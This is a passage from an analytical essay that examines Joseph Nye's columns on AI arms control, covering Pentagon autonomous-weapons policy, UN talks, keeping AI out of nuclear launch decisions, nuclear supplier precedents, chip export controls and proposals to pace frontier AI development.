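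The Ukrainian case is also less clear-cut than he suggested. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may time its own fire and steer itself through the final approach, as long as an operator chose the target. A drone that loses its signal but continues towards a tank its pilot chose works roughly like older homing missiles. It becomes autonomous when it searches for its own target. Autonomy is not the only way around jamming, since both armies have flown drones that pilots control through a long fibre-optic cable.

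Nye was right about the pressure toward more autonomy. In the Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), the defence analyst Paul Scharre described a recent visit to Ukraine, where technology companies were demonstrating new drones to the armed forces. He saw that electronic warfare was leading to more autonomy, and he thought the technology was advancing faster than diplomacy.

### What the Pentagon actually requires

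Nye twice described American policy inaccurately. In 2021 he wrote that the United States distinguishes AI-enabled weapons, which stay under human control, from autonomous weapons, which it says it "will not possess". In 2024 he wrote that the Pentagon had long required a human in the decision-making loop before a weapon is fired.

Directive 3000.09 does neither. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to release a weapon, and the weapon can then select its targets. The 2012 version, in force when Nye wrote the review, had the same wording (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Nine days before the review came out, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) stated that "contrary to a number of news reports" US policy did not prohibit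 developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

The phrases about loops come from the wider debate, but they fit the directive's categories fairly well. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), for instance, treats "semi-autonomous" and "human in the loop" as equivalent.

| Category in the directive | Who selects the target | Usual phrase | Extra review by senior officials |
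|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | In the loop | No |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | On the loop | Yes, except for certain defences of bases, vehicles and vessels |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Three senior officials must approve a weapon that needs the extra review before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the weapon will break off an attack or ask for instructions if it can't finish within the time and area its commander intended. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The procedure requires care in acquiring autonomous weapons but doesn't rule them out.

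The error matters because Nye cited the American position as a reason to think that limits on military targeting might be feasible, as if one major power had already accepted the limit and only the others had to be persuaded. The United States had in fact avoided committing to such a limit, which suggests that it saw real military value in these weapons.

It has since moved further from the policy Nye described. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and ordering an update to the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried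 revision could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing or weakened human judgment. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the preparations for it in early December.

Congress may put some of the old policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgment and specifies what it involves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to make the most of these technologies. The records would help an inspector,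 but the draft provides them for American officials, not foreign governments.

The firmest American refusal in 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude AI models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions.

### The United Nations talks

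Nye's first question was whether all countries would agree, and so far the answer is fairly clearly no. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2024 Nye observed that more than a decade of diplomacy had not produced a ban.

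The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 governments favoured binding rules. But the conference ended on 20 November without agreeing to negotiate a new protocol. A group of experts will keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

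The 98 could negotiate a separate treaty instead of waiting. Governments frustrated with the same convention did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Nye had recommended the same approach for cyber norms. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out the militaries that Nye was most worried about. It could still create a norm that makes the consequences worse for states that use such weapons, which is how Nye defended the cyber norms that Russia had broken.

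### Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons

Nye wrote in 2021 that automation should not be allowed "anywhere near nuclear-weapons systems". He gave this limit only one sentence, but governments have gone further on it than on any other. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Less than four months earlier, Nye had reported that the experts at Aspen had little optimism about AI arms control.

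The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's launch software. It may still hold up reasonably well, because a leader who gives a machine the power to start a nuclear war gives up his own control over the decision. But the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, although most accounts say that officers in a bunker still had the final decision. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war could be tempted to leave that decision to a machine.

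The Lima statement is also much narrower than Nye's sentence. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI could still interpret radar warnings, choose targets or recommend a response to a president with a few minutes to decide. The Senate committee's draft has the same gap. It would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that month in a separate bill.

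## 2024 and 2025: non-proliferation as a precedent for AI

Nye's second column on AI, published on 31 July 2024, begins with Robert Oppenheimer and the other physicists who built the first atomic bomb and worried that it might destroy humanity. Nye wrote that it had not done so yet, but that controlling nuclear weapons had been difficult ever since, and that many scientists now thought AI equally transformational.

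Much of the column reports on the Aspen Strategy Group's summer meeting. In the Oman Observer text, Nye named data, engineers and computing power as the three key resources for AI. He thought China was furthest behind in computing power, because American export controls limited its access to the best chips and to the Dutch machines that make them. The experts at Aspen put China a year or two behind the United States overall. Biden and Xi had agreed the previous autumn to hold talks on AI, but there was "little optimism" at the meeting about arms control.

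Near the end of the essay, Nye cited the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections, and the 1978 supplier agreement, which nuclear exporters had reached "despite intense Cold War competition". He wrote that this precedent "suggests some paths for AI", though there were "obvious differences". He did not specify any of the paths or differences, and he closed by urging governments to move faster.

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison had listed three differences between AI and nuclear technology nine months earlier in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Path to AI Arms Control*. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear technology. AI is digital, so it is hard to count or observe. It also advances too quickly for long negotiations. Allison attended the Aspen meeting too, and came away thinking that no one knew how likely the gravest risks were or what to do about them. Nye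 may have been vague about the paths for the same reason.

### The biological argument

Nye wrote that one of the most frightening dangers of AI is its use in biological warfare or terrorism. He warned that AI lowers costs for "misfits, terrorists, and other bad actors", and quoted a RAND study's estimate that reviving a virus like smallpox could cost as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine could cost over $1 billion.

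Those figures are background about biotechnology, not AI. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) specifies that $100,000 is the marginal cost for a university laboratory, which already has equipment and trained staff. A terrorist group starting from nothing would pay more.

Nye also left out their main result, which was that teams with a language model did not produce significantly more feasible attack plans than teams with only the internet. They asked teams of researchers, most with three members, to play attackers in four scenarios, with seven weeks to plan and up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility. Only four teams had just the internet, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate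 effect. It also tested models from the summer of 2023, so it provides little evidence about what current ones can do.

Nye's example of a group that simply wanted to kill was Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo in 1995. Mouton and colleagues attribute the cult's failure with botulinum toxin to a poor understanding of the bacterium. Aum had money and laboratories, so the missing piece may well have been knowledge, which a sufficiently capable AI model could supply.

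A treaty between governments does not directly restrain a terrorist group. Nuclear non-proliferation still gives some protection, because terrorists who can't make plutonium have to steal or buy it. Nye made a similar point in his last nuclear column, which the Oman Observer ran in May 2025. He wrote that the threat depends on more than a group's own technical ability, because of theft and the black market. Governments that guard the material protect themselves against terrorists as well as other states. The equivalent for AI would be to guard trained models, but companies give many of them away.

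### What Nye thought non-proliferation had achieved

Nye's nuclear columns of 2024 and 2025 contain his evidence that governments can slow the spread of a dangerous technology, though they do not mention AI. In the 1970s, some forecasters expected 46 countries to be reprocessing plutonium by 1990. Kennedy had feared as many as 25 nuclear-armed states, but there are nine today. By Nye's count, only two countries have developed the bomb since the 1970s, although South Africa also built several and later dismantled them. He concluded that slowing proliferation can make all the difference even if governments can't stop it.

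Comparing the policy with those forecasts makes it look more successful than it was. In *We can't lose sight of nuclear nonproliferation*, Nye quotes Kennedy as seeing "the possibility" that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the weapons, which is a warning, not an estimate. The figure of 46 rested on the mistaken belief that uranium was running out, so interest in plutonium would probably have declined anyway. Nye gave part of the credit to American alliances, which made Germany, Japan and dozens of other states feel safe without a bomb. Export restraint probably delayed particular programmes, but it explains much less of the difference between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy thought possible and the actual nine.

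### How the suppliers held back

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using help that foreign suppliers had given for peaceful purposes. France then agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and West Germany was selling Brazil a plant to enrich uranium. If one exporter refused such an order, a competitor might fill it, so exporters had to agree to limit their sales together.

The Carter administration tried to persuade both buyers and sellers. A commission on which Nye had served recommended using uranium once and leaving the plutonium locked up in the spent fuel. As Nye recalled in The Strategist, this angered the American nuclear industry, as well as France, Germany and Japan, whose energy plans relied on plutonium. In 1977 Washington invited other countries to join a two-year international evaluation of how much uranium there was and whether inspectors could safeguard plutonium.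 Nye saw it as a way to buy time while people in many countries learned the true costs. The main suppliers met in London and agreed on guidelines to "exercise restraint", and France and Germany soon suspended the disputed exports. The suppliers agreed on the guidelines in 1977 and published them in 1978, so Nye's columns give both dates.

Pakistan lost the French plant but still built nuclear weapons. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought parts from European companies, often through intermediaries. It tested its first weapons in 1998. Restraint on nuclear exports probably delayed Pakistan by some years. The delay was more useful elsewhere, because countries that waited found that uranium was plentiful and that they did not need plutonium.

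### Chips and the machines that make them

Nye described the supplier agreement and American export controls on AI chips in the same essay, but he never applied the agreement to the chips, so the comparison in this table is not his.

| | Nuclear suppliers, from 1977–78 | AI chip controls, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | The leading exporting countries, including the Soviet Union | The United States, whose companies design the chips; Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them; the Netherlands, where ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines |
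| What they withhold | Enrichment and reprocessing plants and know-how | The most advanced chips and the machines for making them |
| From whom | Mainly countries without the bomb | Mainly China |
| What the buyer can still get | Reactors and fuel, under inspection | Nvidia's H200 chip, under licence |
| Ways round the controls | Stolen designs and parts from intermediaries | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, domestic production |

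The most important difference is that the Soviet Union took part as a nuclear supplier, whereas China is the main customer Washington wants to stop. The parallel would be closer if the United States and China both withheld something from everyone else, such as models that can help design a pathogen. Kissinger and Allison came nearer to this idea than Nye did. They noted that Washington and Moscow, as "duopolists", shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others, and thought the two leading AI powers had a similar opportunity.

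The Commerce Department has been closing gaps in the chip controls for three years. Since November 2023 it has required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is, and in May 2026 it had to restate this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad.

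On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule against such arrangements. Sellers must now check who owns or controls their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Sellers also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

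Chips are much easier to smuggle than a nuclear reprocessing plant. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is around a million chips if each draws between one and two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

Washington has also relaxed some of the controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews certain licence applications through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the easing of controls on chips such as the H200 as part of a wider de-escalation, in which China suspended its export controls on rare earths. Even so, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November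 that China was trying to build its own chips but was probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A buyer that expects the supplier to change its policy again has good reason to build its own chips, even at high cost.

### Diffusion

About six weeks after Nye's column, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argued in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI is too diffuse for non-proliferation. They saw a clear line between civil and military nuclear technology, and noted that it is fairly easy to detect reactors or centrifuges being moved across borders. They saw no such line in AI, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Once a developer releases a model openly, others can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards.

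Their account of the nuclear precedent is too simple. They say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but France, Germany and Japan wanted it for generating electricity, and Nye spent two years arguing with them about it. Governments drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable plants partly through non-proliferation policy. Governments might draw one for AI too, but it would have to separate models by capability, because the same model can serve peaceful and non-peaceful purposes.

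On the spread of models, however, the evidence since 2024 mostly supports Klyman and Piliero. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and alter it. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest public American models by some months. Amazon released an American alternative, Ergo, on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

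If Bessent is right about China's chips, an American lead of many years in hardware has produced a lead of only months in published models. The real lead may be longer, because American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. But delay is less useful than it was in the 1970s, when countries that waited often lost interest in plutonium. A country or group that waits for AI will find the same capability cheaper and easier to get. Delay still helps if governments use the time to build defences, such as vaccines or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

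Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control advanced chips and so influence who trains the most powerful models, but they would rely mainly on norms for what happens afterwards. Their examples include the 2015 US–China promise on commercial hacking and the Incidents at Sea agreement, which they would adapt so that governments warn each other of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs.

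Nye had already used both examples in his cyber columns, because governments could not count or contain computer code. His preference for norms therefore answers much of the objection that AI is too diffuse to control, although he never made this argument about AI himself.

Norms can restrain governments that care about their reputations or fear retaliation, but they do little to stop a terrorist with a laboratory. Klyman and Piliero propose that companies assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before release. This is more useful against terrorists, provided the assessment can stop a release.

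McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, proposes combining a treaty that would stigmatise the most dangerous uses of AI with government controls to back it. Governments would track chips, as they track plutonium, and license companies. McNamara concedes that AI is easier to copy than a bomb, but notes that the non-proliferation treaty has endured while many US–Russian arms treaties have not. This gives some support to Nye's choice of precedent.

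### Companies in the lead

Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Carter had also faced a powerful industry, and Nye recalled hostile questioning by a Senate committee. But governments owned the nuclear weapons and could refuse to license nuclear exports. The most capable AI models belong to companies. If those companies agree to hold a model back, they may break competition law, so such agreements may well need government approval.

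On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

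According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks has a point, since large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones, and a government that gets its facts from the laboratories will tend to write rules that suit them. But the waiting period and the power to block training would burden the leading companies most, including Amodei's.

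The international evaluation of the 1970s suggests a partial remedy, though Nye did not draw this lesson for AI. It gave governments estimates that did not come from the companies selling the plants, which let them question the industry's view that the world had to move to plutonium. McNamara warns that such independence is harder to find in AI, where experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were.

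### How much time governments have

Nye wrote that the first nuclear agreements took two decades, but only when discussing cyber conflict. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the first cooperation would come in about 2042. Kissinger and Allison reported in 2023 that some experts expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years. If those experts are right, a government that waited until 2042 would be about 14 years late.

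The first understanding between the United States and China came much sooner, when Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear launch decisions two years after ChatGPT appeared. Nye counted voluntary norms as cooperation in the cyber case, so the Lima statement should count too. Turning such statements into enforceable rules may take far longer. McNamara estimates that negotiating the non-proliferation treaty and bringing it into force took about 25 years.

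The supplier agreement that Nye chose as a precedent for AI also took much less than two decades. The exporters settled their guidelines about three years after India's test. They could do so partly because there were few of them and the treaty and its inspectors were already in place. AI has no comparable treaty or inspectors.

Kissinger and Allison thought that the United States and China should start talking immediately. Biden and Xi would first meet privately to explain how they saw the risks and what their countries were doing to prevent catastrophic uses. Scientists from both countries would then advise on the next round, followed by formal negotiations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kissinger and Allison rejected a halt to AI development, arguing that no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Biden and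 Xi did meet that November, but McNamara called the result a "nebulous" agreement to hold more talks.

McNamara suggested that one power could instead take a voluntary step to reduce risk and press the others to match it. He thought the European Union was most likely to go first, partly because it lags behind in AI. That may also make its example less persuasive to the leading powers, which would have more to lose by slowing down.

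The United States and China have since made some progress on their own. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel resembles what Klyman and Piliero proposed, and the rules of the road that Nye wanted for cyber conflict.

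Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne reported that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. This goes well beyond the Lima statement, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls against China three days before the meeting, and Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.
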